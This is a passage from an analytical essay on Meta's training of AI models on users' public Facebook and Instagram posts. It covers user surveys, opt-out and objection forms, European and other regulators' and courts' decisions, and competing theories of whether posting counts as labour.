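The photographer also posts to attract clients, and training may work against that, because a company that trains on her pictures can sell a substitute for her work. An image generator can take some of her business without copying her photos. Gelling went further, writing that an illustrator who advertises on Instagram is in effect plagiarised whenever someone types the right prompt. That is too strong, because models rarely reproduce a single picture. During the dispute over Muse Image, which concerned reference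 use, the talent agency CAA told Axios that artists should be able to set their own terms, including restrictions and a way to monitor use. A photographer can negotiate such terms when she licenses a picture to a magazine, but not when she accepts Instagram's licence.

### What users know and want

Users were trying to refuse permission long before generative AI. Snopes' *Does a ‘New Facebook Rule’ About Use of Photos Start Tomorrow?* traces a chain message, in circulation for at least a decade, in which people declare that Facebook may not use their pictures without written permission. The message couldn't change the contract, because the terms require Meta to sign any amendment. It responded to a rule that didn't exist, so it is poor evidence about AI, but it suggests that some people who stayed on Facebook didn't think staying meant agreeing.

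More direct evidence comes from Germany, where noyb (2025), an Austrian privacy group, commissioned the Gallup Institute to survey 1,000 Meta users. It published the results that August, a little over two months after Meta began training on European posts. By noyb's account, 27% had not heard of Meta's plans, and only 7% (10% of men and 4% of women) "actually want" Meta to use their data for AI training. About 40% of Instagram users remembered Meta's notice in the app, and 39% of Facebook users remembered its email. Among those aged 16 to 30, only 21% remembered Meta telling them.

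noyb had threatened to sue Meta over the training, and its presentation leans towards its own side. It treats people who don't remember a notice as people who never saw one. It gives the share who had heard of the plans as 73% in one place and "almost two thirds" in another. It also applies the German result to all 274 million or more of Meta's EU users and arrives at 68.5 million who had never heard, although 27% of 274 million is about 74 million. Most importantly, wanting something is a higher bar than agreeing to it. Many people don't want their neighbours to build an extension but would say yes if asked.

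Even so, 7% is very low, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that users had broadly agreed. Awareness was probably lower among the users whose posts went into Meta's first models. These Germans had received notices and lived through months of news coverage, while the earlier users had neither before the training took place.

Surveys like this don't explain why people who object keep posting. In *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) interviewed 12 people for about an hour each: three researchers, three developers, three activists and three data workers. They call one type they met the "reluctant data contributor", a person who would withdraw their data from AI training if they knew about it and had the chance.

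One interviewee, given the pseudonym Sabrina, is a volunteer moderator on a platform whose posts developers use to train language models. She knows this because she is also a researcher, and says that most of her fellow moderators don't think about it. As she sees it, she can either "opt out of the community", which means a lot to her, or put up with the training. Maddie, who works in research at a non-profit, realised that her public blog posts had become training data and described the people behind such data as "unknowing, perhaps unwilling participants". A third interviewee, Falen, was happy with her role. A mental health company pays her to annotate therapy sessions for its AI, and she can swap a session for another if it is too distressing.

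In Ajmani and colleagues' account, people must be informed before they can consent, and must consent before they can have a real say in how their data is used. Sabrina is informed but can't consent. Her case also shows that the private setting doesn't work for everyone, because a moderator has to work in public view.

Twelve people can't show how common this is, and these twelve were unusually well informed. Ajmani and colleagues recruited them through researchers' chat groups, campaigners' mailing lists and moderators' forums. Their definition of a reluctant contributor also includes a prediction about people who don't yet know, which interviews with people who do know can't test. If someone told Sabrina's colleagues, they might be as unhappy as she is, or they might not mind. The German survey suggests that few of them would be pleased.

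## What users can refuse, and what regulators and courts have decided

At the end of August 2023, about four weeks before it disclosed its use of public posts, Meta added a form called "Generative AI Data Subject Rights" to Facebook's Privacy Center. People could use it to ask to see, correct or delete personal information Meta was using for generative AI, or enter another request in a text box. MyJoyOnline's *How to stop Meta from using some of your personal data*, which carried a report by the American broadcaster CNBC, called the form an "opt-out tool".

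But the form didn't cover users' own posts on Meta's services. gHacks' *Ask Meta to delete or block your personal data from third-party sources* reproduced its options, which concerned only information "from third parties", meaning material Meta had obtained from outside its own services. Today's General Counsel's *Meta Lets You Restrict Their Use of Your Personal Data* explained that users still couldn't restrict what Meta did with their data on Facebook, Instagram or Threads. If the owner of the beach photo had also put it on her blog, she could have asked Meta to delete any copy taken from the blog, but Meta could still have trained on the same picture from Instagram.

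Meta also didn't promise to grant the requests. The form asked for the person's country of residence, and Gizmodo suspected that Meta would refuse requests from people in countries where the law didn't require it to comply.

Artists who tried the form had no success. In October 2023, Kate Knibbs reported for Wired that some of them called it a "fake PR stunt" (*Artists and writers frustrated with lack of opt-out tool*). Meta wanted evidence that its models had trained on their work. It hadn't published its datasets, so an artist had to find a prompt that made a model reproduce something recognisably theirs, according to the passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Meta Says There Is No Way for Users to Opt Out*. Models rarely reproduce a single picture, so a photographer would probably have failed this test even if Meta had used her whole portfolio. Any company needs some way to check requests, but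 Meta could have searched its own datasets, which the artists couldn't do. Meta told Knibbs that the form was not an opt-out tool and that it had no intention of deleting information from its own platforms.

The form has since become narrower. According to Redact's *Facebook AI opt out guide*, it now accepts requests only from people worried that their personal information has appeared in an AI response, and it doesn't offer deletion. Redact sells privacy software, so it has an interest in making Meta's tools look poor, but anyone can open the form and check.

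### Legitimate interests

Europeans have a stronger right to refuse, though Meta doesn't have to ask them first. Consent is only one of six possible grounds for using personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). News reports often get this wrong. For example, Cole (2026) wrote in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, an article for the technology site 404 Media, that the regulation "requires explicit consent to use personal data".

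In October 2026, a regional court in Cologne ruled that Snapchat needed explicit consent before using people's messages to its chatbot for advertising, according to Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Snapchat darf KI-Chatdaten nicht einfach für Werbung nutzen* (2026). The case was not about AI training.

For training, Meta relies on legitimate interests. The EU's Court of Justice has set out a test with three parts, all of which a company must pass:

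1. The company, or someone else, has a legitimate interest in using the data. Making money can count, but the interest must be real and clearly stated.
2. The use is necessary, which means that no less intrusive method would serve the purpose equally well.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh the company's interest.

A shopkeeper who points a camera at the till has a legitimate interest in preventing theft. The camera may be necessary if a better lock wouldn't stop shoplifters. Customers probably expect a camera there, and it reveals little about them, so the shopkeeper would normally pass the balancing test. The same camera in a changing room would fail the test, no matter how much was being stolen.

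The company makes this assessment itself, and a regulator or court may later disagree with it. People can also object to the use of their data, and the company must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons to continue.

### The pause of 2024 and the start of training

In March 2024 Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it wanted to train its language model on posts by European adults. The DPC is Meta's lead data protection regulator in the EU because the company has its European base in Dublin. Users learned of the plan that June from an email about privacy policy changes due to take effect on the 26th. The law professor Paulina Jo Pesch found the email cryptic and the objection form very hard to reach. Her article *AI hot mess* (2025) reports that content creators and news outlets published step-by-step guides to finding the form.

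On 6 June, noyb announced that it had complained to regulators in 11 countries and asked them to use an urgent procedure. It argued that the new policy would let Meta use non-public data as well as public posts, and that users would have no effective right to be forgotten because an objection applied only to future use. Four days later, Meta replied that it would train only on public content. It said its AI needed to learn from Europeans' languages, cultures and history to work well for them. Within days, Meta postponed the training at the DPC's request.

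The DPC wanted an answer that would hold across Europe, so in September it asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, for an opinion on AI models and personal data. The Board extended its usual eight-week deadline because the subject was complex, and adopted the opinion on 17 December 2024.

The Board accepted that legitimate interests could be a lawful ground for training AI on personal data, which defeated the simplest argument against Meta, that it always needed consent. But the Board didn't approve any company's plan, including Meta's. It left regulators to judge each case, and suggested they ask whether the developer could use anonymised or synthetic data instead, and what people could reasonably have expected. Those expectations depend on whether the data was public, the person's relationship with the company, where the company got the data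 and what privacy settings it offered.

Meta took a revised plan to the DPC. After hearing from other regulators, the DPC recommended further protections, and Meta responded with changes that included an objection form and the removal of some details that identify people. On 14 April 2025, Meta announced that training would start soon. It then notified users by email and in its apps, and they had about six weeks to object before training started on 27 May. The DPC didn't forbid the training, but told Meta to report in October on whether its protections were working.

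Taylor Wessing's *Meta vs Verbraucherzentrale NRW* (2025) cites press reports that Hamburg's data protection authority, which supervises Meta's German office, had opened urgent proceedings and intended to bar Meta from training AI on Germans' data for at least three months. The authority dropped the plan on 27 May, the day the training began, because of a court ruling in Cologne and for the sake of what it called a consistent European stance.

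### The Cologne ruling

On 12 May, the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW asked Cologne's Higher Regional Court for an injunction against Meta. The court heard the case on 22 May and refused the injunction the next day. Because the application was urgent, the judges made only a summary examination, and Meta had to show only that its account of the facts was more likely than not.

The judges readily found that Meta had a legitimate interest. The company wanted to offer an assistant, suited to local habits, that could answer questions in chats, help plan a holiday and draft texts. It was about to start training, so the plan was not speculative.

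The necessity test was harder to settle. The consumer organisation argued that Meta could use anonymised or synthetic data, or only people's exchanges with its AI, and that it would have to show that it needed every item of data. The judges saw no alternative that was reliable enough. They also reasoned that if the law permits training on this ground, it can't impose conditions that no developer could meet. Copying more pages from the open web would be worse for the people concerned, because Meta's protections wouldn't apply there, and it wouldn't supply the same regional material.

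This is a good answer to the demand to justify every item, but it explains less convincingly why Meta needed Facebook and Instagram posts, since the company had built Llama 2 without them. Meta's case therefore rests largely on its claim that users' posts would teach its AI about local life. Pesch doubts that anyone, even Meta, knew whether training on the posts would substantially improve the model.

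In the balancing test, the judges considered how much the training would intrude on people and whether those people could have expected it. Anyone could already see the posts, and search engines could find them, so training would rarely expose a person to new embarrassment or trouble at work. The judges acknowledged that a model can memorise and reproduce personal data, that people can't see how it works, and that Meta could remove data from a trained model only to a limited extent.

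The judges decided that users could expect AI training from 26 June 2024, the start date Meta had first announced. The Hamburg authority had suggested 27 May 2025, almost a year later. Users who posted before 26 June 2024 may have expected Meta to improve its products in general, but the judges didn't think that expectation covered AI training.

Yet they allowed Meta to use older posts too, mainly because the owner could still refuse by objecting or making the posts non-public. They also gave Meta's interest extra weight because the EU had declared in its AI Act that it wanted to be a world leader in safe and trustworthy AI.

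The right to object therefore made up for users not having expected their posts to be used for AI training. That is reasonable for people who knew they had a decision to make, but most of the German users in noyb's survey didn't remember Meta's notices. The judges also decided that Meta didn't need consent, so the ruling doesn't support the claim that users had given it.

### People in other people's posts

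The judges acknowledged that a person who appears in someone else's post, such as a sister in a beach photo, can't object to its use. Only the account's owner can make the picture private or object, and nobody can object on behalf of an institution's account, such as a nursery's page of children's photos.

The judges still found the intrusion small enough to allow. A model is unlikely to repeat information that appears only once in a huge dataset. Meta also told them that later training would exclude any data it had to delete, so that the data's influence would fade. Research on memorisation broadly supports the first point, though not for widely reposted pictures.

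The law is stricter about sensitive information, which includes a person's health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. To use it, a company needs more than legitimate interests. It also needs an exception, such as explicit consent or the fact that the person has "manifestly made public" the information themselves. A man who writes publicly about his own chemotherapy has done that. But if only his niece mentions it, by posting "Good luck with the chemo, Uncle Jim", that exception doesn't apply because he didn't make the information public himself.

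The judges were sure that Meta's training data would contain posts like the niece's, and that the exception didn't cover them. They allowed the training anyway, relying on a 2019 Court of Justice ruling about search engines. Like Meta, a search engine handles sensitive information without looking for it, and the ban applies only after the person concerned asks for a result to be removed. By analogy, the ban would apply to Meta only after Uncle Jim asked it to remove his data. The judges said that otherwise nobody could train generative AI on very large datasets in the EU, and that lawmakers who wanted Europe to lead in AI can't have intended that. They accepted that a full trial might require the Court of Justice to decide the point.

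A second German court has since cast doubt on the analogy. SOMI, a Dutch consumer foundation, applied for an injunction in June 2025, a month after training began. The Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court (2025) rejected the application on 12 August because the foundation had known of the plan since April and had waited too long to claim urgency. But the judges said in passing that Meta was very probably breaking the rules on sensitive data where posts contained information about people without accounts.

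Meta had said in its own evidence that its model was extremely unlikely to produce private people's personal data, but it hadn't ruled this out. The judges reasoned that if the model can produce such data, the data must be in the model and in the dataset behind it. They also pointed out that people can look themselves up in a search engine but can't check whether they are in a training dataset. That seems right, and it is a serious problem for the Cologne court's reasoning. Uncle Jim can search for his own name and find a page he wants removed, but he can't find out that his niece's comment is in Meta's dataset. The judges' remarks aren't binding, though, because they decided the case on urgency.

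### How far the Cologne ruling goes

The Cologne case also involved the EU's Digital Markets Act, which bars the largest platforms from combining personal data from separate services without consent. Meta was putting Facebook and Instagram posts into one dataset. The judges read the ban as covering only the deliberate linking of one person's data across services, for instance to build an advertising profile. They acknowledged that some German legal scholars disagreed.

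Pesch thinks the judges got this wrong, since the law exists to stop large platforms from exploiting the advantage of having so much data. She also reports that they had taken the opposite view in the courtroom the day before. According to two people who were there, one involved on the consumer organisation's side and the other an independent observer, the judges said the plan would clearly break the Digital Markets Act and suggested that Meta wait two or three months or start with data from one platform. Meta refused and said using only one platform was impossible. Pesch accepts that judges may change their minds overnight, so the reversal alone doesn't show that they were wrong.

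Her complaints about the evidence are stronger. The court relied on statements from a Meta product director that, by her account, were not in the form German law requires for such affirmations. It also gave considerable weight to a one-page DPC press release, issued the night before the hearing, that cited no provision of the GDPR. She goes too far in suggesting that the judges didn't realise Meta was training a general-purpose model. Their judgment never names Llama, but they noted Hamburg's distinction between AI that merely improves an existing service and models that anyone can use.

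Other lawyers were happier with the result. Freshfields (2025), an international law firm, wrote that the court had "convincingly dismissed" the application. Even Pesch gives Meta some credit for announcing its plans and letting users object, which arguably gave them more control than X or LinkedIn had. Many X users found out from a viral post that the company was training its Grok model on their tweets.

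The ruling is final only as a decision on an urgent application, according to the German law firm Loschelder (2025). A full trial could still reach a different result. As of December 2026, no European court appears to have given a final ruling on whether Meta may train on public posts without consent.

### Objecting in practice

Europeans who want to object to the use of their public posts have to find the form first. A 2026 study of popular apps, reported in PPC Land's *Meta drops Instagram AI tagging tool*, found that objecting took eight actions on Facebook and eight on Instagram. That isn't many for someone who knows where to go, but a single switch in the settings would be much easier.

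Fast Company Middle East criticised Meta's notice to Europeans for its faint link to the objection form, placed next to a large blue "close" button, and for the discouraging phrase "If your objection is honored". The magazine also claimed that Meta had to honour every objection, which slightly overstates European law. In practice, Meta seems to accept objections readily. Cole found two Instagram users who had filled in the form, which asks for a reason, and had received an email approving their objection.

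Meta says that even after it approves a person's objection, it may still use information about them in other people's public posts. So the owner of the beach photo can keep her own copy out of future training, but not a copy that her sister posts publicly.

Meta doesn't appear to have published how many people have objected. The best-known figures are for people who reposted messages in the belief that this counted as a refusal. More than 130,000 Instagram users shared one such message, according to Popular Science's *Angry Instagram posts won't stop Meta AI from using your content*. Hundreds of thousands of people shared another, according to Ramsey's *'Goodbye Meta AI' viral post*, written for the British consumer organisation Which?. Neither message had any legal effect. Their popularity suggests that a lot of people wanted to refuse and didn't know how, although reposting takes a second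 and some people probably did it just in case.

A count of objections would be hard to interpret. If Meta announced that 2% of Europeans had objected, it couldn't conclude that the other 98% didn't mind, because many never noticed the emails.

### Britain, Brazil, Australia and the United States

Meta's treatment of users elsewhere has followed local law quite closely. When Fortune asked why Meta didn't offer an opt-out everywhere, a spokesperson said users could object "depending on where people live" (*Meta admits in Australia hearing that it trains AI on user data*, 2024).

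Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and Meta paused its plans there in June 2024 too. It restarted much sooner than in the EU, announcing on 13 September that it would train on British adults' public posts over the coming months. Ramsey's *Facebook and Instagram plans to use UK posts to train AI models* reports that Meta promised in-app notifications, a clearer route to the objection form and more time to use it. Meta also said it would honour earlier objections. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, said it would monitor the training but had not approved it.

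Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, went further than any European regulator in July 2024, when it ordered Meta to stop using personal data to train AI, with a fine of 50,000 reais for each day it disobeyed. The authority doubted that legitimate interests were a valid legal ground for the training, and it was worried about poor information for users, obstacles to objecting and the use of children's data. It lifted the ban on 30 August, after Meta agreed to notify users, make objecting easier and leave out the data of under-18s for the time being. Meta still didn't have to ask users for permission before using their data.

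Australians and Americans have much less protection. Meta gave Australians no opt-out, and the United States has no general federal privacy law. When Cole, whose accounts are American, used software to make her computer appear to be in London, she could see the option to object, but according to the form it was available only "to people in certain regions".

| | Notice of AI training | Right to object | Enforcement |
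|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Notifications in the apps from 2024 | Yes, by form | Regulator monitored the training without approving it |
| Brazil | Notices to users, agreed before the ban ended | Yes, by a simplified form | Ban in July 2024, lifted on 30 August |
| Australia | No comparable campaign reported | No form; users can make posts private | Senate inquiry, with no order to stop |
| United States | No comparable campaign reported | No general federal right | Mainly private lawsuits |

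A few American states have stricter laws on particular kinds of data. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before they collect certain biometric data, including scans of face geometry. Facebook and Instagram users have brought a proposed class action there, accusing Meta of harvesting their facial data to train AI. Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims* reports that Meta has asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that it is exempt because it has a financial services subsidiary and that the users can't show it used their particular photos.

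This second argument puts the users in much the same position as the artists in 2023. They need proof that Meta holds and doesn't publish. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, which an artist filling in a form can't do, but only if the users' case survives long enough.

A British case could matter more for payment, although it isn't about AI. In July 2026 Meta lost an appeal in a competition claim brought on behalf of millions of Facebook users, according to Law360's *Meta Fails To Cut Novel Damages From Facebook Data Claim*. Meta had tried to stop them from seeking "user damages", which are usually based on what someone would reasonably have paid for permission to use something. The users haven't won any money yet, but if a court calculated such a sum for personal data, people who object to AI training could cite it as a precedent.

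### Muse Image and the business terms

Meta made two quick retreats in 2026, and both came after protests by organised groups.

The first, in July, was over Muse Image's opt-out account-tagging feature, which concerned reference use rather than training. Axios reported that Meta didn't tell people when someone had made an AI picture of them. Public Citizen, an American campaign group, said that Meta had "once again chosen the creepiest possible path". Alexandr Wang, head of Meta's AI laboratory, at first said only that the company was thinking about what to do next.

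Meta withdrew the feature within days, saying that it had meant to give people control but that the feature had "missed the mark", according to an Associated Press report carried by AsiaOne, *Amid criticism, Meta reins in new AI tool* (2026). The actors' union SAG-AFTRA praised the decision.

The other retreat was over new terms for business accounts. On 15 October the journalism site Nieman Lab reported that the terms, due to take effect on 30 October, would let Meta copy content from websites linked to those accounts. *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta’s New AI Training Terms. Now, They’re On Pause* (Cole, 2026) reports that Meta could use the content to "provide, develop, improve, research, train, and maintain the integrity of" its products. A newspaper with a Facebook business account might therefore have given Meta permission to train on its whole website, and the wedding photographer might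 have done the same with a portfolio she had deliberately kept off Instagram.

Meta said it only wanted accurate information about products for sale, to use in advertisements and recommendations, and wasn't trying to scrape news sites. On 16 October it removed the word "train" and limited the use to "advertising and business products". That was a real concession, but legal experts told Nieman Lab that the permission was still very broad. A company can "develop" and "improve" an AI advertising tool by training it.

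At the request of 180 media companies, a Norwegian court suspended Meta's terms on 28 October until it could fully assess whether they were lawful. A Brazilian court also issued an injunction. On 30 October, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority opened an investigation into whether Meta was abusing a dominant position by imposing unfair terms on publishers and advertisers. Tameez (2026) reported in *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* that Meta had already postponed the start to 20 November, and that it paused the changes indefinitely on 5 November.

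During the dispute, Maria Pallante, the head of the Association of American Publishers, argued that by writing such terms Meta was "implicitly acknowledging that permission is required" to develop its products with creative works. This argument is weak because companies often ask for permission they don't think they need, in case a court later disagrees. Meta's licence for ordinary posts also doesn't prove that it needs one for training.

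Publishers could refuse together, backed by lawyers and a competition regulator, which gave them bargaining power that a single Instagram user lacks. Their success didn't help ordinary users, because Meta could already train its AI on people's public Facebook and Instagram posts, as the Associated Press noted in *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* (2026). Neither the withdrawal of the Muse Image feature nor the pause in November changed that.

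## What counts as labour

The regulators and courts that dealt with Meta's training treated posts mainly as personal data, and none of their decisions depended on whether making a post is work. Scholars and statisticians use "work" and "labour" in several technical senses, some of which include many things people do for fun, though most people wouldn't call posting a birthday photo work.

Four definitions of labour matter most to the dispute. Statisticians wrote one to measure the economy, and critics of capitalism developed another. A third is part of an argument for a market in data, and a fourth is part of a plan to give users more influence over technology companies. A birthday photo can be labour under one definition and not under another, and none is enough by itself to determine whether anyone owes the photo's owner money.

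### The statistical definition

When economists first estimated national income, they left out most of the cooking, cleaning and child care that people did for their own families. To measure this work, the economist Margaret Reid needed a way to separate it from everything else people do at home. In *Economics of Household Production* (1934) she proposed what economists now call the third-person criterion. It counts an activity as productive work if you could pay someone else to do it for you, as you could with cooking dinner but not with eating it.

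The BEA, which compiles America's national accounts, uses this test to decide what counts as household production. Child care counts because many parents pay for it, while watching television doesn't because nobody would pay someone to do it for them.

The International Conference of Labour Statisticians' *Resolution concerning statistics of work, employment and labour underutilization* (2013) set the first international statistical definition of work. It defines work as any activity that people perform "to produce goods or to provide services", whether for others or for themselves, and whether or not they are paid. The definition excludes begging and stealing, which produce nothing, and self-care such as washing. It also excludes anything that another person can't do on your behalf, such as sleeping, learning and "activities for own recreation". A presentation by the International Labour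 Organization, which convenes the conference, confirms that an activity has to meet this third-person criterion. The conference's *Resolution to amend the 19th ICLS resolution concerning statistics of work* (2023) amended the standard but left this definition unchanged.

In this scheme, employment is only the work that people do for pay or profit. Volunteer work is unpaid, non-compulsory work for others, including companies. Unpaid help on Facebook can therefore count as volunteer work even though Meta makes a profit.

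Whether a post passes the third-person test depends on how you describe the activity. You could hire a photographer for a birthday party, and celebrities pay people to run their accounts, so someone else can produce and publish pictures for you. But most people post birthday photos to share the day with their friends, and an employee can't do that for them.

The 2013 resolution counts a man who fishes to feed his family as a subsistence food producer, but not a man who catches the same fish for fun. If purpose decides how fishing is classified, it should probably also decide whether posting on social media is labour, and most birthday photos are posted for recreation.

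Wood (1997), in *The First World/Third Party Criterion*, objected that Reid's test implicitly applies a market standard, because it recognises unpaid activity as economic only if it resembles something people buy. Wood was writing about unpaid domestic work, but the objection also applies to social media. When Instagram launched in 2010, hardly anyone could have hired a person to run their account, and now many people can. It would be odd if posting had become work because an industry grew up around it. The ILO's wording avoids some of this problem because it depends on whether someone else *could* do the activity, whereas the BEA's depends on whether people *would* pay for it.

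The test also depends on what the activity is to the person doing it. That Meta could have paid photographers for pictures of birthday parties shows only that the pictures are useful to Meta. A museum might pay a fortune for a drawing that Picasso made for fun as a child, but that wouldn't mean he was working when he drew it.

### From television audiences to free labour

The Canadian scholar Dallas Smythe would have rejected the BEA's example. In a 1977 essay, "Communications: Blindspot of Western Marxism", he argued that commercial broadcasters' real product was audiences, which they sold to advertisers. He called this product the audience commodity and described the programmes as a "free lunch" to attract viewers. In his view, viewers worked for the advertisers by learning which brands to buy, so watching television was unpaid labour.

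Smythe's theory fits Meta's advertising business quite well, since Meta also gives people something free and sells their attention. It fits AI training much less well, because a company that trains a model on a beach photo uses the picture itself, whether or not anyone ever looked at an advertisement beside it.

*Free Labor* (Terranova, 2003; first published in 2000) focuses more on what people make. It describes free labour as "simultaneously voluntarily given and unwaged, enjoyed and exploited". Its examples include building websites, modifying software, chatting, and reading and contributing to mailing lists. Terranova rejected the idea that labour means employment, drawing on Italian Marxists who believed that production had spread from the factory throughout society.

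One of the essay's cases was already a dispute about pay. America Online, then a leading internet provider, had about 15,000 volunteers, some of whom hosted its chat rooms. In early 1999, seven of them asked the US Department of Labor to investigate whether the company owed them back wages. They had once enjoyed the work, but Terranova didn't think this counted against them, because people want to make things and talk to each other, and a business can profit from that without forcing anyone.

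The idea of free labour describes public posts better than Smythe's theory does, but its limits are unclear. If it includes reading a mailing list, it may include almost everything people do online.

Christian Fuchs, an Austrian media scholar, combined Smythe's argument with Marx's theory of value and applied it to social media. Surplus value is Marx's term for the value workers create beyond what they receive in wages. Fuchs argued in 2010 that users of commercial platforms create it too, because their posts, contacts and browsing go into a product that the platform sells. The Marxist measure of exploitation is

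rate of exploitation = surplus value ÷ wages,

and since users receive no wages, Fuchs concluded that the rate tends towards infinity.

*The Ideological Reproduction*, a paper that uses Facebook as its example, grants that Smythe's analysis applies to digital media and asks why users would "labour for free". Part of its answer is an ideology that makes unpaid labour look like civic participation. The question is a good one for readers who already accept that users are labouring, but others have a simpler explanation, which is that users like showing people their photos.

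### Two objections to the critical tradition

Adam Arvidsson and Elanor Colleoni criticised Fuchs's theory of value in a 2012 article, "Value in Informational Capitalism and on the Internet". In Marx's theory, a product's value depends on the labour time needed to make it. Arvidsson and Colleoni argued that value on social media has little to do with labour time and depends more on relationships and reputation, and that much of Facebook's worth came from investors' expectations. They also divided Facebook's 2010 profit of $355 million by its 500 million users and got about 71 cents each for the year, a very small sum given that Fuchs's theory puts the rate of exploitation at infinity.

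Fuchs replied that exploitation depends on unpaid hours, not dollars. He also argued that time matters to a platform because people who stay longer see more advertisements and leave more data, which is a fair answer for advertising.

Measuring labour by time works less well for training. A photographer might spend ten hours on a picture that Meta's filters discard, while a snapshot that took two seconds goes into the dataset. Even among the 2,000 pictures Meta selected for fine-tuning Emu, a random 100 produced most of the improvement that the full set did. Marx had a partial answer, since he held that only socially necessary labour time counts, but nobody has a sensible way to work out how much time is socially necessary for a picture of a beach.

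However, Arvidsson and Colleoni's objection does not refute Terranova's broader claim. Users could be doing labour even if Fuchs is wrong about how to measure its value. Writing novels is work, for example, even though a novelist's income has little to do with the hours spent on each book.

Hesmondhalgh (2010) argued in *User-generated content, free labour and the cultural industries* that unpaid labour isn't necessarily exploited labour. Most cultural production in history has been unpaid. Children practise the piano and adults coach football teams at weekends, and the music and football industries later draw on the resulting talent, but few people think those industries owe them wages. He thought the complaint that people were exploited when they uploaded photos to Facebook was about as pressing as a demand to pay every amateur coach. He also worried that putting a price on such activities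 would bring the market into parts of life that are better without it.

Hesmondhalgh did take some unpaid work seriously. His main example was internships in the media, which let companies avoid paying for work and shut out young people who can't afford to go without a salary. He also pointed out that feminists who campaigned about housework objected to an unfair division of labour as well as to the missing wage. On this view, someone who shows that posting is unpaid labour still has to show that it is unfair.

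He also took labour to mean more than activity. In its broadest sense it is any exertion of body or mind, but he noted that people usually use the word where there is some compulsion. That is a reasonable account of ordinary usage. It would exclude nearly all posts of birthday photos, but it might include those of a self-employed decorator who needs customers and would rather be doing something else.

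AI training has changed the facts since Hesmondhalgh wrote. His article reports the media scholar Mark Andrejevic's distinction between the content users create, over which they keep some control, and the data they generate about themselves, which platforms collect and sell. In 2009 a user's photo was content and the record of who clicked on it was data, but AI training now uses the photo as data too. The comparison with the football coach is now less convincing, because no company records his Saturday sessions to build an automated coach.

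### Data as labour, capital or raw material

Economists and technologists with no commitment to Marx have also argued that users do something like work. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018) contrasted two views of data. In the prevailing view, data is capital, something a company owns and uses to produce other things, and the company creates it by observing people who allow it. They preferred to see data as "at least partially" labour, because users help to create it.

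Proponents of treating data as labour rather than capital give practical reasons. They argue that treating it as capital gives users little incentive to contribute good data and concentrates the gains in a few companies. It also feeds the fear of automation, because people see machines taking over tasks but don't see their own part in training them. On incentives, for example, someone who posts a beach photo with the caption "needed this" has no reason to describe the picture properly, and a model learns little from the caption. If people were paid for their data, some might write better captions.

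"Should We Treat Data as Labor?" proposes a policy, which it suggests competition, organised data workers or regulation might bring about, more than it claims that people taking photos at a birthday party are already working. The proposal's success depends partly on whether payment would produce better data. It probably would for captions or for writing in languages that models handle badly, but probably not for birthday photos, which people take anyway. Paying for each picture might mostly produce many bad pictures.

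In *Platform Capitalism* (2017), Nick Srnicek rejects the comparison with labour. He treats data as a raw material that platforms extract and refine, like oil, with users' activities as its natural source. His main reason is that competition under capitalism makes employers push workers to produce more in less time and at lower cost. People writing birthday messages on social media face no such pressure.

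This is a strong objection to Fuchs because it uses Marx's own idea of how capitalism changes work. It is weaker when applied to people who use Instagram as part of a business. They face pressure to post often and copy whatever is doing well, though it comes from rivals and a ranking system instead of a manager.

A record of someone's location is a by-product of going somewhere, so "raw material" is a fairly natural name for it. A public post, unlike oil or a location record, is something a person chose to make, in a form they meant others to see. Posts can still be raw material for Meta as well as the product of somebody else's work, because the term leaves open how a thing came to exist. A sawmill's raw material is timber, which a forester worked to produce. Marx reserved the term for things that earlier labour had already altered, such as ore that miners had dug out and that was ready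 for washing.

### Data labour and its six dimensions

*The Dimensions of Data Labor* (Li, Vincent and colleagues, 2023) has the widest definition of the four. It defines data labour as "activities that produce digital records useful for capital generation". The activity must create or improve data, and the data must help someone to generate capital. Data labour can be paid or unpaid, and people can do it without knowing. One of the paper's examples is posting an article that later turns out to be useful for training a language model.

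They then describe six ways in which data labour varies. Each is a matter of degree.

- Legibility is whether people know that a company is capturing what they do. Someone who posts a photo or rates a restaurant knows this. Someone who picks out images to prove they aren't a robot may not realise they are labelling them.
- End-use awareness is whether people understand how the data makes money. It can fall without their doing anything, because companies find new uses for old data. A researcher in computer vision who uploads a photo probably has more of it than most users.
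- The collaboration requirement is whether people do the activity together. Searching the web is solitary, while discussions on a forum are not.
- Openness is whether the public can use the resulting data, as it can with Wikipedia but not with the location records from a phone. Public Instagram posts fall somewhere between, since anyone can look at them but Meta's terms forbid others to collect them automatically without permission.
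- Replaceability is whether other people could easily supply the same thing. Many people can correct a spelling mistake, but few can write in a language that training data barely covers.
- Livelihood overlap is whether the activity is part of how someone earns a living.

These dimensions help predict how much influence a person could have over the company that uses their data labour, but they don't determine what counts as data labour. The owner of the beach photo knew that Instagram had the picture but didn't know before 2023 that it might train an image generator. Plenty of other people photograph beaches, so withdrawing hers would hardly affect Meta. The wedding photographer may have been equally unaware of the training, but her livelihood is at stake, and Li and colleagues suggest giving priority to people in her position.

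Collaboration among users can make protest easier or harder. Members of an online community can organise a protest because they know each other, as Reddit users have done, but a member who leaves alone loses the community. People can stop using a search engine without that loss, but they have no easy way to find other users and stop together.

An obvious objection is that the definition covers too much. Li and colleagues explicitly include leaving a location trail on a smartphone. By the same wording, a woman who wears a sleep tracker performs data labour all night if the maker uses her readings to improve its product. Yet the statisticians list sleeping as an example of something that isn't work. If "labour" includes both coal mining and sleeping, calling an activity labour does little to show who deserves wages for it.

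The paper's purpose helps explain this breadth. Li and colleagues wanted to identify everyone whose data companies depend on, because those people might be able to bargain. They don't assume that everyone in this group should be paid. It is often very hard to say what one piece of data is worth, and they suggest that some people may benefit more from a say in how companies develop AI. So even if posting is data labour, a user still needs a separate argument for payment.

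### Six cases

The table applies the four definitions to six things people do on or for a service like Instagram or Facebook. It covers only the activity, not what a company later does with the result.

| Activity | Statistical definition | Critical tradition | Data as labour | Data labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posting a birthday photo | No: own recreation | Yes: free labour | Partly: the user helped create the data | Yes |
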